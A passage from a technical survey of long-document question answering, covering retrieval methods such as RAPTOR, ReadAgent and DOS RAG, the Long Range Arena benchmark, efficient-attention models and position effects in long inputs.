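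Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, kept the original text alongside the summaries. Their system builds a tree from the bottom up:

1. It cuts the text into chunks of about 100 tokens and turns each into a vector.
2. It groups chunks with similar vectors, wherever they occur in the book. A chunk can belong to several groups.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, summarises each group.
4. The summaries become new chunks, and the process repeats until no further grouping is possible.

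To decide how many groups to make, RAPTOR minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k · ln(N) − 2 · ln(L)

where N is the number of chunks, k the number of adjustable values in the grouping model and L how well the grouping fits the vectors. A 60,000-token story has about 600 chunks, and ln(600) ≈ 6.4. If another group needs 50 more values, the first term grows by 320, so the extra group is worthwhile only if it raises ln(L) by more than 160.

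RAPTOR compares a question with every chunk and every summary at once and takes the closest ones until it fills its token budget. It can therefore retrieve a summary of several scenes for a question such as how Cinderella found her happy ending, and original text for a question about a detail.

On NarrativeQA, adding RAPTOR's tree of summaries raised Rouge-L from 23.5 to 27.9 with BM25, from 29.6 to 30.9 with DPR, and from 29.3 to 30.9 with SBERT, a general-purpose model for turning text into vectors. RAPTOR beat all earlier systems on Meteor, but Izacard and Grave's system still scored higher on Rouge-L and Bleu. The reader in these tests, UnifiedQA, received only 400 tokens per question, or about four chunks. Four chunks of a novel contain very little of the plot, so summaries probably help most in this setting.

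ReadAgent, which Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, lets the language model choose what to reread. The model goes through the book, decides where to end each page, and shortens every page to a gist. Given a question, it reads all the gists, picks pages to reread, and answers using the full text of those pages in place of their gists. For the average Gutenberg book in the test set, the gists total 2,217 words, about 3% of the original. They fit within the 8,000-token limit of PaLM 2-L, the Google model used in the paper.

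Because of the problems with Rouge-L, they also asked PaLM 2-L to judge whether each answer agreed with a reference. On books, the strict version of this rating accepted 53.6% of answers from BM25 with four pages, 55.8% from the gists alone and up to 60.6% from ReadAgent. The film scripts show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Method, film scripts | Accepted by the model judge | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
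| BM25, four pages | 50.2% | 20.2 |
| Gists alone | 54.7% | 23.4 |
| ReadAgent, one page | 57.7% | 26.0 |
| ReadAgent, up to three pages chosen one at a time | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The last version has the same Rouge-L as BM25, but its share of accepted answers is 14 points higher. The same model wrote and judged the answers, so it may be lenient with its own phrasing, but this applies to every row. The paper's headline 32% gain in Rouge-L over the best retrieval baseline on books also looks wrong, because its own results (22.6 against 19.7) give 15%. Dividing the film-script score by the book baseline gives exactly 32%.

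### Simple retrieval at equal token budgets

RAPTOR and ReadAgent were developed when reader models could accept only a few thousand tokens. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) asked whether such multi-stage systems are still worthwhile with readers that accept tens of thousands. They gave every system the same token budget, raised in steps from 1,500 to 40,000, because earlier comparisons often gave systems different amounts of text.

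Laitenberger and colleagues compared the two systems with a simple method, DOS RAG (for "document's original structure"). It cuts the text into chunks of up to 100 tokens, ranks them by similarity to the question, takes the highest-ranked ones until it reaches the length limit, and puts them back in document order. Kočiský and colleagues had ordered their chunks this way in 2017. A second baseline, Vanilla RAG, uses the same chunks but leaves them in order of similarity. It is therefore RAPTOR without the summaries and DOS RAG without the reordering, so each feature could be tested separately.

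All methods used the same embedding model and, on NarrativeQA, GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The evaluation covered 10,391 questions on 352 of the 355 test stories, because the files for the other three were empty. The scores are Rouge-L.

| Method | 1,500 tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS RAG | 16.8 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| Vanilla RAG | 15.6 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
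| RAPTOR | 10.7 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.2 |

ReadAgent, which sets its own input length, scored 21.4 with an average of 34,000 tokens per question.

DOS RAG beat RAPTOR and Vanilla RAG at every token budget, and the other four measures show the same pattern. Putting the chunks in their original order added 1.2 points at 1,500 tokens and 2.7 at 20,000. Fifteen chunks are too few to make much sense as a story in any order, but 200 chunks in sequence start to resemble an abridged book.

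Summaries made RAPTOR worse than Vanilla RAG, by 4.9 points at the smallest budget and 1.7 at the largest. This contradicts the results of Sarthi and colleagues, although Manning is an author of both papers and the new tests used RAPTOR's official code. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it instructed the reader to reply "Not found in context" unless the answer was explicitly stated. Questions like the one about Oscar and Dana have no explicit answer in the script, and a refusal scores zero. Every method used the same instruction, but it may lower the scores of some mixtures of summaries and text more than others. It may also partly explain why these scores are lower than those of older and weaker readers.

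DOS RAG's lead over ReadAgent is smaller. At 10,000 tokens the two are nearly level, with DOS RAG 0.3 points ahead on Rouge-L and 0.2 behind on Meteor, although Laitenberger and colleagues write that DOS RAG does better with a third of the tokens. From 20,000 tokens it leads on all five measures, by 1.1 points on Rouge-L. ReadAgent also needs a pass through the book to write the gists and several model calls for each question.

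They found the same ranking on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On the English questions of ∞Bench, with documents averaging 184,000 tokens and GPT-4o as the answering model, DOS RAG scored 93.1% at 30,000 tokens, Vanilla RAG 87.8% and RAPTOR 85.0%. ReadAgent scored 90.3% with 86,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini did best with 10,000 tokens and slightly worse with more, so the right amount of text depends on the model. On QuALITY, whose passages average under 6,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the whole text and 90.4% with DOS RAG.

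Laitenberger and colleagues conclude that retrieving original passages and keeping them in their original order should be the baseline for any more elaborate system. The evidence supports this for questions about one long document with short or multiple-choice answers, which they acknowledge is all they tested. Retrieval and long-context reading have also largely merged on NarrativeQA, where DOS RAG does best when it gives the reader model about 19,000 tokens, a third of an average story.

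Other researchers have found more value in trees of summaries. *Recursive Abstractive Processing for Retrieval in Dynamic Datasets* (2024) reports that RAPTOR and a related method consistently beat plain retrieval on NarrativeQA. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) uses RAPTOR as its main retriever because it did best on questions that require understanding the whole document. *DTCRS* (2026) tests a newer tree method on NarrativeQA against DPR, RAPTOR and systems from 2021 or earlier, so a gain over them does not show that a tree of summaries would beat DOS RAG.

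### Current models and whole books

Laitenberger and colleagues gave the model full documents only on QuALITY, although an average NarrativeQA story would also have fitted into GPT-4o-mini's window of 128,000 tokens. Bonomo and colleagues tested current long-context models on both the original and cleaned questions and concluded that both sets remain challenging. Some of the difficulty in the original set comes from its faulty questions and scoring, so low Rouge-L scores are weak evidence that models can't read a novel.

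Newer benchmarks use longer texts. *NovelQA* contains questions about English novels of more than 200,000 tokens, over three times NarrativeQA's average. Its reference answers are secret so that models cannot learn them.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid sentences in book text of up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and asked models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions and cite the lines they had used. In one case the text includes the fact that a character, Stuart, has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish. When a question depended on two hidden sentences, models often cited only part of the evidence. When the text contradicted what models had learned in training, the gap widened between how often they answered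 correctly and how often they also cited the right lines. NarrativeQA cannot reveal such problems because it does not mark the passages that support an answer.

This matters more for famous books, which a model may already know. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimates how much of each book different models have memorised. It estimates that Llama 3 70B memorised 37% of *A Game of Thrones*, 10% of *A Wrinkle in Time* and less than 0.5% of *A Little Life*. Memorisation also varies greatly between models. Llama 3 8B memorised less than 1% of *A Game of Thrones* and Qwen2.5-72B about 1%, but Qwen2.5-72B memorised 19% of *A People's History of the United States*.

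These are mostly modern books, while NarrativeQA's come from Project Gutenberg, whose texts are free to copy and therefore likely to appear in training data. A model doesn't need to remember the text word for word to answer the questions, because crowd workers wrote them from Wikipedia plot summaries, which most language models have probably seen in pre-training. For the 320 questions attached to the wrong book, a model that remembers the right book could even do better than one that carefully reads the book it is given.

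None of these studies measures how many NarrativeQA questions a current model can answer without the story, so the value of g for such models is unknown. BART's score of 16.83 without any text dates from 2021 and comes partly from chance overlaps in wording. In 2017, Kočiský and colleagues masked the names of characters and places, much as Welbl and colleagues masked WikiHop's candidates. Masking names would make it harder for a current model to recognise a famous plot by its cast, although distinctive events could still reveal which story it is.

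## Long Range Arena: testing long inputs without pre-training or retrieval

In 2020 most pre-trained models could take in only 512 tokens at a time, far less than a NarrativeQA story and less than most inputs in WikiHop, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Longformer, ETC and Big Bird raised the limit to 4,096 and ranked first or close to it on those four benchmarks. Tay and colleagues built Long Range Arena to compare the designs of such models without pre-training.

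### Why long inputs are expensive

A Transformer gives every token i a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. At each layer it calculates how strongly token i should draw on token j:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The new vector for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. An input of n tokens needs n² of these comparisons. For 512 tokens that is about 262,000, and for 4,096 tokens it is 16.8 million, or 64 times the work for eight times the text. When Tay and colleagues measured a small Transformer, its memory use rose from 0.85 to 9.48 gigabytes per chip as the input grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 symbols.

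Longformer compares each token only with a window of 512 tokens around it, 256 on either side. For a 4,096-token input, this takes 4,096 × 512, or about 2.1 million comparisons. Cutting the text into eight separate pieces of 512 tokens takes the same number of comparisons, but a sliding window has no fixed boundaries that can separate a sentence from its context. Each layer also passes information on, so after 12 layers it can have moved up to 12 × 256 = 3,072 tokens in either direction, though only through many intermediate tokens.

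Global tokens provide a shorter route. A global token attends to every token in the input, and every token attends to it. Longformer makes the words of the question global, and on WikiHop also the candidate answers. A 20-token question adds only about 164,000 comparisons. Beltagy and colleagues tested Longformer on WikiHop without the separate parameters it normally has for global attention, and it scored 72.2%. With global attention removed as well, it scored 65.5%.

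ETC has a narrower window but more global tokens, including one for each paragraph or sentence. On Natural Questions, its mid-sized version has a 169-token window and 230 global tokens, so it makes about 2.6 million comparisons, almost three quarters of which involve a global token. Big Bird adds links between randomly chosen parts of the text, so that any two tokens are only a few steps apart. But the version that topped the leaderboards is the ETC variant, which uses no random links. Wherever both papers report a given test score, the figures agree.

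*Big Bird* also proves a limit on any such shortcut, using the task of finding, for each vector in a list, the vector furthest from it. Full attention can do this in one layer by comparing every pair. If the number of comparisons per layer grows only about in proportion to the list's length, the number of layers must grow almost in proportion too, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. It isn't clear that any question about a document resembles this task, since a question usually tells the reader what to look for.

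### Scores, pre-trained weights and a paragraph filter

The table shows test scores for the largest version of each model, next to the best rival that *Big Bird* lists.

| Benchmark and score | Longformer | ETC | Big Bird | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop, accuracy | 81.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 78.3 |
| TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages, F1 | 77.3 | – | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| HotpotQA with ten paragraphs, joint F1 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
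| Natural Questions, long answer F1 | – | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Natural Questions, short answer F1 | – | 57.9 | 57.9 | 64.1 |

On TriviaQA, Fusion-in-Decoder came within 0.1 points of Big Bird, even though its encoder processes each passage separately. On Natural Questions, the long-input models were better at choosing the right paragraph but clearly worse at picking the exact phrase.

All three models started from RoBERTa's weights. RoBERTa has a learned vector for each of its 512 positions, and Beltagy and colleagues copied the set eight times to cover 4,096 positions. Before any further training, the mid-sized model predicted hidden words almost as well as RoBERTa, at 1.96 bits per character against 1.85 (lower is better). With random position vectors, it scored 10.3. In effect, Longformer had most of its knowledge of language before its own training began.

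In *ETC*, starting the large model from RoBERTa's weights instead of random ones raised its development score on Natural Questions from 76.1 to 78.2 for long answers, and its WikiHop accuracy from 77.0% to 79.8%. The mid-sized model allows a more direct comparison of input length and pre-training. It scored 72.5 on long answers with 4,096 tokens, 74.0 when the input length doubled, and 74.6 when the amount of pre-training doubled instead. Going from 512 to 4,096 tokens had added 4.7 points to a simpler version, but from there, more pre-training helped at least as much as longer inputs. Comparing different models is harder, because Big Bird's pre-training used 16 times as much computation as Longformer's, according to Beltagy and colleagues.

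Longformer also had a step that resembles retrieval. On HotpotQA, one Longformer processed all ten paragraphs and selected at most five, and a second answered from those. This added about 4.2 points of joint F1 over a single pass, even though the longest HotpotQA input, at 3,560 tokens, fits within Longformer's 4,096-token limit. ETC and Big Bird processed the ten paragraphs in one pass. On TriviaQA, where the average context has 6,589 tokens, Longformer dropped everything after the first 4,096.

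### Six tasks for models trained from scratch

Tay and colleagues wanted tasks that any efficient Transformer could attempt, that needed no elaborate pipeline, and that researchers without industrial computing resources could run. They ruled out pre-training and extra training data, and chose six classification tasks:

| Task | Input | Length in symbols | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | A nested list of operations on digits | Up to 2,000 | 10% |
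| Text | A film review, read letter by letter | Up to 4,000 | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two scientific papers, read letter by letter | 8,000 | 50% |
| Image | A small grey photograph, read pixel by pixel | 1,024 | 10% |
| Pathfinder | A drawing of dashed lines, read pixel by pixel | 1,024 | 50% |
| Path-X | A larger drawing of the same kind | 16,384 | 50% |

A short ListOps input is [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]. The inner operations give 2 and 5, so the answer is the largest of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 5, which is 5. In the Text task, the model classifies a review as positive or negative. In Retrieval, it predicts whether one paper cites another after encoding each separately as a vector, much as DPR does with questions and passages. In Pathfinder and Path-X, it predicts whether a dashed line connects two circles.

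Some of this length comes from the way the input is split. Beltagy and colleagues count about 300 word pieces in the average film review, which fits comfortably into RoBERTa. Splitting the reviews into letters makes them several times longer and much harder. Models without pre-training score in the high 80s when they read whole words and in the mid-60s when they read letters.

To check that the tasks involve distant information, Tay and colleagues defined the required attention span. For a token i, it is the average distance to the other tokens, weighted by attention:

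span(i) = Σ weight(i, j) · |i − j|

If a token puts a weight of 0.5 on its neighbour, 0.3 on a token 10 places away and 0.2 on one 500 places away, its attention span is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 500 = 103.5. Long Range Arena averaged this span over all the attention modules of its best plain Transformer and 1,000 examples per task, and found rather high values on every task.

The name "required attention span" overstates what the measure shows. An untrained model that spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 symbols has an average span of about 340, a third of the input. The span measures how far one particular model attends, and Tay and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might need only a shorter range.

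### What the 2020 results showed

They compared a plain Transformer, a simple model with only local attention and nine efficient variants, all with the same fixed settings for each task. These are the accuracies of six of the models:

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bird | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Plain Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
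| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Performer | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.07 | 63.58 | 59.59 | 44.24 | 71.71 | 51.24 |
| Local attention only | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |

No model learned anything on Path-X, so the averages exclude it. Random guessing would average 34%, 21 points below the best model. Big Bird beat the plain Transformer by 0.6 points, used less than a third of its memory at the longest input tested for efficiency, and ran at about the same speed. Performer, which estimates the attention weights instead of calculating them, was almost six times as fast.

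Local attention came last, as it should on a test of long-range ability. The gap comes mostly from ListOps and Text, where the local model scored at least 11 points below the plain Transformer. Tay and colleagues presented the results as a starting point and warned that more careful tuning might change the order, which it later did.

### Equal tuning and equal pre-training

Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021) tested eight kinds of attention in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, first on the three text-based tasks and then on ordinary documents. They trained small two-layer models until the models stopped improving. Accuracy on the citation task rose to about 80%, from an average of 55% in the original paper, largely because the original training runs had been stopped early. The local window model, now with one global token, scored 37.4% on ListOps, compared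 with 15.8% for the local model of Tay and colleagues. Average accuracy across the three tasks was between 59.3% and 61.7% for all eight kinds of attention.

They then built each kind of attention into a model the size of RoBERTa-large. They pre-trained all eight models from scratch on the same long documents for the same number of steps, with similar memory use, and fine-tuned them on three practical tasks. The table compares the two sets of results. In the page ranking task, the model must find the Wikipedia page that answers a Natural Questions query. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a right page in first place, 1/2 for second place and so on, multiplied here by 100.

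| How the model saves comparisons | Long Range Arena, text tasks | TriviaQA F1 | Page ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local windows, in blocks | 61.4 | 72.9 | 85.0 |
| Local windows, sliding | 61.6 | 70.7 | 83.2 |
| Long-Short: windows plus a compressed copy of the input | 61.7 | 71.4 | 84.5 |
| Sinkhorn: learns which blocks to pair | 60.6 | 68.5 | 80.9 |
| Reformer: groups similar tokens | 60.3 | 67.5 | 83.6 |
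| Linformer: compresses the input | 59.3 | 65.2 | 80.3 |
| Nyström: estimates weights from a sample | 61.7 | 57.3 | 83.1 |
| Performer: estimates weights with random features | 61.0 | 31.9 | 66.8 |

Nyström tied for first place on Long Range Arena but came seventh on TriviaQA. Performer was 0.7 points behind the leaders on Long Range Arena and 41 points behind on TriviaQA. No model beat the blockwise local windows on TriviaQA or page ranking, and the sliding windows came first on the third task, detecting extremely partisan news articles. The text tasks in Long Range Arena did not distinguish good long-document models from bad ones.

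This comparison is not entirely even, because Xiong and colleagues gave global tokens to every model except Linformer, Nyström and Performer, whose designs don't easily allow them. On TriviaQA these tokens are the words of the question. Without them and without overlap between neighbouring blocks, the local model's F1 fell to 61.0, below Linformer's 65.2. Removing only the overlap did no harm (73.2). So local windows win on TriviaQA when every part of the document can also attend to the question, and the three models without global tokens might have done better with them.

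The same experiments suggest that answering TriviaQA questions takes little long-range reading. In the version without overlap, each document token attends only to its own block and the question. Enlarging the block from 64 to 256 tokens raised F1 from 68.9 to 73.2, and doubling it again added only 0.3. When Xiong and colleagues started this version from RoBERTa's weights, it scored 77.9, about the same as Longformer's 77.8, with half the pre-training computation. In page ranking, a model that could use only the first 256 tokens of each page did as well as the full blockwise model, probably because the answer tends to appear near the top of a Wikipedia page.

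These results support Tay and colleagues' doubts about question answering as a test of long inputs, but undermine the benchmark they proposed instead.

### How much distant text the models use

Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2023), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, tested seven models on seven language datasets. They started from pre-trained weights and limited the context available to each model by cutting the input into separate segments. If a model gains nothing from longer segments, it isn't using distant text, even if its design allows it to.

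On TriviaQA, Longformer's F1 rose from 54.3 with 128-token segments to 63.9 with 512-token segments, then leveled off, reaching 63.7 with no segmentation. Giving the question's words global attention raised it to 73.0, and the advantage was larger on longer documents. This fits the block experiments of Xiong and colleagues. The useful long-range connections on TriviaQA are between the question and each passage, while connections between distant passages add little. Such a model works much like a retriever, scoring each passage against the question, but does so inside one network.

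Other tasks showed similar results. Longer inputs didn't help Longformer link distant mentions in coreference resolution, where a model decides which expressions refer to the same person or thing. When models had to judge whether a long document supports a given statement, a RoBERTa that read at most 128 tokens scored 49.0, while Longformer and Big Bird scored 44.4 and 18.1 with no limit. Longer inputs helped modestly with summarising. On government reports, a text-generating version of Longformer went from 53.9 to 56.6 on a word-overlap score when it no longer had to read in segments of 512 tokens.

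They also found that Performer probably collapses because each layer's error feeds into the next. They took a 12-layer model already trained on coreference and replaced its layers one by one with Performer's approximation. Replacing one or two layers hardly changed the score, but replacing all twelve cut it from 78 to about 20. Long Range Arena uses models with only a few layers, so it would not reveal this problem.

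One weakness of the study is that the models were pre-trained differently. Qin and colleagues did not retrain them all because of the expense, so their results are better evidence about how each model behaves than about which design is best.

### Pre-training on the task itself

Tay and colleagues excluded pre-training to make the comparison fair and reduce the computation it required. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta tested whether this did make the comparison fair. They pre-trained a plain Transformer, the same size as in the 2020 paper, using only each task's training examples without the labels. The model learned to fill in hidden symbols (15% of the text, 10% of each ListOps expression, half of each image), and then learned the task as usual.

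| Task | Trained from scratch | After pre-training on the task's own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 59.8 |
| Text | 64.3 | 89.3 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 88.6 |
| Image | 42.4 | 74.2 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 88.5 |
| Path-X | chance | 87.7 |
| Average, with chance on Path-X counted as 50 | 53.7 | 81.3 |

The gain of about 28 points is far larger than the 9-point gap between the best and worst models in 2020. A plain Transformer can learn Path-X, so the failures in 2020 came from the training and not from attention itself.

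The low scores from 2020 also encouraged researchers to develop alternatives to attention. One of these, S4, carries a running summary along the sequence instead of comparing tokens, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the input's length. With larger models, S4 trained from scratch averaged 86.1, against 74.3 for a Transformer. Pre-training on the task inputs raised the averages to 86.8 and 86.2, narrowing the gap from about 12 points to about half a point. S4 still has an advantage on very long inputs. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, where Amos and colleagues list the Transformer as computationally infeasible, pre-training raised S4's accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1%.

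Amos and colleagues argue that extra training time does not explain the gains from pre-training. Their models trained from scratch had stopped improving, and the gains remained when both versions used the same amount of computation. Pre-training on ordinary text helped less. A 70-million-parameter model pre-trained this way averaged 68.0 on the benchmark, compared with 62.8 for the same model starting from random weights.

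Tay and colleagues were right that pre-training can hide differences between architectures, but removing it distorts the comparison in another way. A model trained from scratch must learn from a limited set of labels that nearby letters form words and nearby pixels form lines, so an architecture with these assumptions built in has an advantage even if it is no better at connecting distant information. Giving all the models the same pre-training, as Xiong and colleagues did with text and Amos and colleagues did with the task inputs, addresses the original concern more directly.

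It is also unclear how much the tasks depend on distant symbols. Amos and colleagues found that S4 worked better on some kinds of input when its settings let the influence of earlier symbols fade quickly, although its standard settings, which make that influence fade slowly, should suit a long-range test. On the text tasks, the two-layer local models of Xiong and colleagues came within 0.3 points of the best average. Both results are hard to reconcile with the high attention spans reported in 2020, but neither proves that nearby symbols are enough to find the answers, since a global token can still collect information from the whole input.

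### Rankings that change with the tasks

Dehghani and Tay, who had both worked on Long Range Arena, soon raised a more general problem with multi-task benchmarks, which is that the choice of tasks can change how models rank. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) took the scores of over 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of tasks. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

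Long Range Arena is open to the same criticism. Big Bird had the best average in 2020 without winning a single task. Without ListOps, the Sparse Transformer moves from eighth place to first with an average of 59.78, followed by Performer with 59.76 and Big Bird with 59.75. These differences are too small to be meaningful, as was Big Bird's original lead. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging rewards models that do reasonably well at everything, although a user may need only one of the tasks. For example, a model's ability to trace dashed lines matters little to someone who wants to answer questions about contracts.

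The question answering benchmarks have the same problem. Big Bird leads on WikiHop, TriviaQA and the long answers of Natural Questions, but not on HotpotQA or the short answers of Natural Questions. A paper that reported only HotpotQA and the short answers would show Big Bird as a strong second.

### Is retrieval part of the task?

Long Range Arena (2020) lists a separate retrieval model among the drawbacks of successful question answering systems. This seems unfair for open-domain questions, because finding the evidence is a large part of the problem. The English Wikipedia in Beltagy and colleagues' training data has about 2.1 billion tokens. An input of 4,096 tokens holds about one part in 500,000 of it, and an input of a million tokens less than one part in 2,000. Even if a model could accept all of Wikipedia at once, Longformer's windows would need about 1.1 trillion comparisons per layer,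 and full attention about four million times as many. Any practical system therefore has to search the corpus or rely on what it memorized in training.

The objection makes more sense given that Tay and colleagues were comparing ways of calculating attention, and a better retriever can raise a score without any change in attention. A benchmark that tests question answering well can therefore be a poor test of attention, and calling its systems "highly engineered" is a criticism only when the benchmark is used to test attention. *Big Bird* raises a related complaint, that systems such as ORQA and REALM take a lot of engineering and are hard to train.

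*Big Bird* also suggests that long inputs and search can work together, since a model that reads more text can use a less accurate search. On Natural Questions, taking BM25's top 100 passages instead of its top 20 closes about three quarters of the gap in recall to DPR's top 20, but the 80 extra passages can also mislead the model that reads them.

The objection is strongest when the documents come with the question, because retrieval is then avoidable. Longformer's result on HotpotQA complicates it. The model could read all ten paragraphs together, but it still did better after discarding at least half of them. Beltagy and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to removing distracting text, which had also helped BiDAF on WikiHop.

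## The same questions inside long-context tests for language models

Long Range Arena excluded pre-trained models from its comparison. By 2023 some pre-trained language models accepted 100,000 tokens at once, and researchers needed to know how well they read ordinary text of that length. Most teams that built tests for this reused existing datasets, and four of the five question answering benchmarks were among them.

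### Old questions, longer inputs

Researchers usually group such tests into suites and report the scores together. SCROLLS (2022) includes NarrativeQA, and LongBench (2023) includes NarrativeQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *∞BENCH*, count only four of LongBench's 21 tasks as new. RULER (2024) consists mostly of synthetic puzzles but also borrows HotpotQA questions. *HELMET* (2024) uses all of the five benchmarks except WikiHop, and Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, use three of the five.

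| Suite | Benchmarks reused | Length of input in tokens | Source of the extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCROLLS | NarrativeQA | The whole story | None |
| LongBench | NarrativeQA, HotpotQA, TriviaQA | Mostly around 8,000 to 10,000 | Distractors for HotpotQA, worked examples for TriviaQA |
| RULER | HotpotQA | Adjustable, beyond 128,000 | Distractors |
| HELMET | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, NarrativeQA | 8,000 to 128,000 | Distractors that a retriever ranks highly |
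| 100-LongBench | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, NarrativeQA | 2,000 to 128,000 | Other articles, chosen at random |

WikiHop appears in none of these suites. LongBench and 100-LongBench do contain 2WikiMultihopQA, a separate multi-hop dataset from 2020 with a similar name.

A test made of natural documents has a fixed length, so it goes out of date as context windows grow. Llama 2 accepted about 4,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000. A test builder can avoid this by adding distractors, up to the model's limit, and can ask the same question at several lengths. In a fixed collection, the average score mostly reflects performance at the most common length. Yang and colleagues found this on LongBench's news summaries, where each model's average was close to its score on inputs under 4,000 tokens.

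The gold passage is always in a padded input, so r is 1 and the score depends on a, the accuracy of reading.

### Moving the gold passage

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how the position of the gold paragraph affects a model's answers, using 2,655 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Each input contained the gold paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, followed by the question. The distractors were the Wikipedia passages that Contriever found to match the question best, excluding any that contained an accepted answer. A question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, for example, comes with passages about other scientists. They changed only the position of the gold paragraph, and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere.

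The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, about 2,900 tokens in all, next to two reference scores.

| Model | No passages | Gold passage only | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
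| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo loses 22 points when the gold passage moves from first place to tenth, and ends up below its score with no passages. If the model found the passage for a share f of the questions and answered the rest from memory, its score would be g + f·(a − g), where g = 56.1 is its score from memory and a = 88.3 is its score when it finds the passage. This gives f = 19.7 / 32.2 ≈ 0.61 at the first position but −0.07 at the tenth, and a share can't be negative. The distractors must therefore also have made the model miss some questions it could answer from memory, much as unhelpful paragraphs did in the PopQA experiments of Mallen and colleagues.

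Two of the four models, Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, lose more points from the presence of other text than from the position of the gold passage, although the paper's title suggests that position is the main problem. Their scores vary by less than five points across positions. Even with the gold passage in its best place, they score 16 and 26 points lower, respectively, than when they see that passage alone.

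Longer inputs made the dip deeper. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window scored 76.9 when the gold passage came first among 10 passages and 73.4 when it came first among 30. Its worst score over all positions fell further, from 61.0 to 50.5. On inputs that also fitted the version with the smaller window, the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at each position.

Liu and colleagues found that replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which are easier to rule out, raised accuracy but did not remove the dip. Some distractors also contain a reasonable answer. For example, when asked which team Robert Griffin III plays for, the annotators answered that he was a free agent, while the Wikipedia copy has him at the Baltimore Ravens. But restricting the test to questions that the AmbigQA annotators considered unambiguous gave similar results.

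Another possibility is that the models process the passages before they know what to look for. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and here the question came last. Liu and colleagues therefore put the question both before and after the passages. This worked very well on a synthetic task, in which the model has to return the value paired with a given random identifier, but it barely helped on Natural Questions. With 300 pairs in the synthetic task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst score rose from 45.6% to 100%. Finding an exact string is evidently easier than deciding which of 20 related passages answers a question. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect on the identifiers even without the repeated question, yet it correctly answered no more than about 60% of the Natural Questions items with 20 passages.

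"Lost in the Middle" also tested the models on the ordinary search task, where the input may not contain the evidence. Going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points and Claude-1.3's by about 1, although the retriever's recall was still rising. The higher recall helped little because the extra text made the models less likely to answer correctly when the evidence was present.

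### Position in longer inputs and newer models

The longest inputs in that experiment averaged about 4,400 tokens, less than the shortest in HELMET. *HELMET* runs the same kind of test at up to 128,000 tokens, with the answer at six evenly spaced depths, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and the identifier task. The models generally did best when the answer was near the end and had trouble with the middle and earlier parts. Some, such as Llama-3, still favoured the beginning to some extent, but on long inputs they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. The symmetrical dip reported in 2023 therefore does not always occur. Zhang and colleagues report no dip in the middle on inputs of over 100,000 tokens.

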